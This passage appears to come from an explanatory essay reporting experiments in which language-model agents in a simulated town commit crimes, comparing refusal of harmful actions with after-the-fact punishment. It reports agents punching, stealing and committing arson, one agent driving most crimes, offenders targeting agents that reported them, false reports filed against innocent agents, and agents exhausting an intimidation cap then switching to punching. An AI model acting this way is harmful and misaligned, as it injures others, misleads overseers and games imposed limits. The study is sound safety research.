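### Enforced rules in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested some simpler designs on language models. They rebuilt the town from *Emergence World* and filled it with ten agents running on Grok, the model whose town had been the most violent. Their four studies had 79 main runs in total, each lasting two or three simulated days. They compared software that refuses a harmful action with punishing the agent afterwards. All three authors helped design the software, but they registered each study in advance and published every run.

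These are the totals from the second study, with five runs per rule:

| Rule | Crimes |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 |
| Punishment after proof from witnesses | 267 |
| Punishment after proof from a signed record | 260 |
| Refusal in advance | 0 |

The zero is a result of the design, because the software refused every attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or commit arson. Refusal had less effect on survival in the first study, because lack of energy was a major cause of death. An average of five agents in ten survived with refusal, compared with four in ten without any enforcement. After the researchers made it easier to recharge, none of the five towns with refusal collapsed.

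Few victims reported crimes in the second study, because they had to walk to the police station. In the third study they could report from anywhere. The signed record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses proved 42%, and the towns that used the record had 118 crimes, compared with 154 in the towns that didn't. But punishment barely affected Anchor, an agent instructed to create conflict, which committed 86% of the crimes. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, so some punishments may have made the conflict worse.

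The fourth study came closest to testing a false trigger. It divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform and filed 55 false reports against the others' agents. All 55 reports got an innocent agent punished when that organisation also judged them, but none did when the other organisations checked the record themselves. The wrongly punished organisations' agents didn't retaliate more than usual. They attempted five crimes against the cheating organisation's agents, compared with six when that organisation was honest. This result may not carry over to automatic pledges set off by an error, because none of these agents had committed to retaliating and the false reports were deliberate.

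The first study also tested caps by allowing a limited number of each kind of crime. The agents never exceeded the limits, but in one run they used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. A cap on frozen deposits might similarly lead purchasing agents to cancel more orders.

Experiments have tested language-model agents with verified triggers, caps and outright refusal in this town, and with contracts and mediators in *CoopEval*. The evidence described here for surrogate goals, renegotiation and token games consists of theorems and the search through random games. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) outlines early work on testing whether models reason in ways that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

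Researchers could test the central assumption with a small experiment. They could give a model two versions of the desert game, first the one with armies and then the one with leaders and a pretended war, running each several hundred times in several prompt formats. If the model demanded the desert more often in the second version, switching to it could leave one of the countries worse off.
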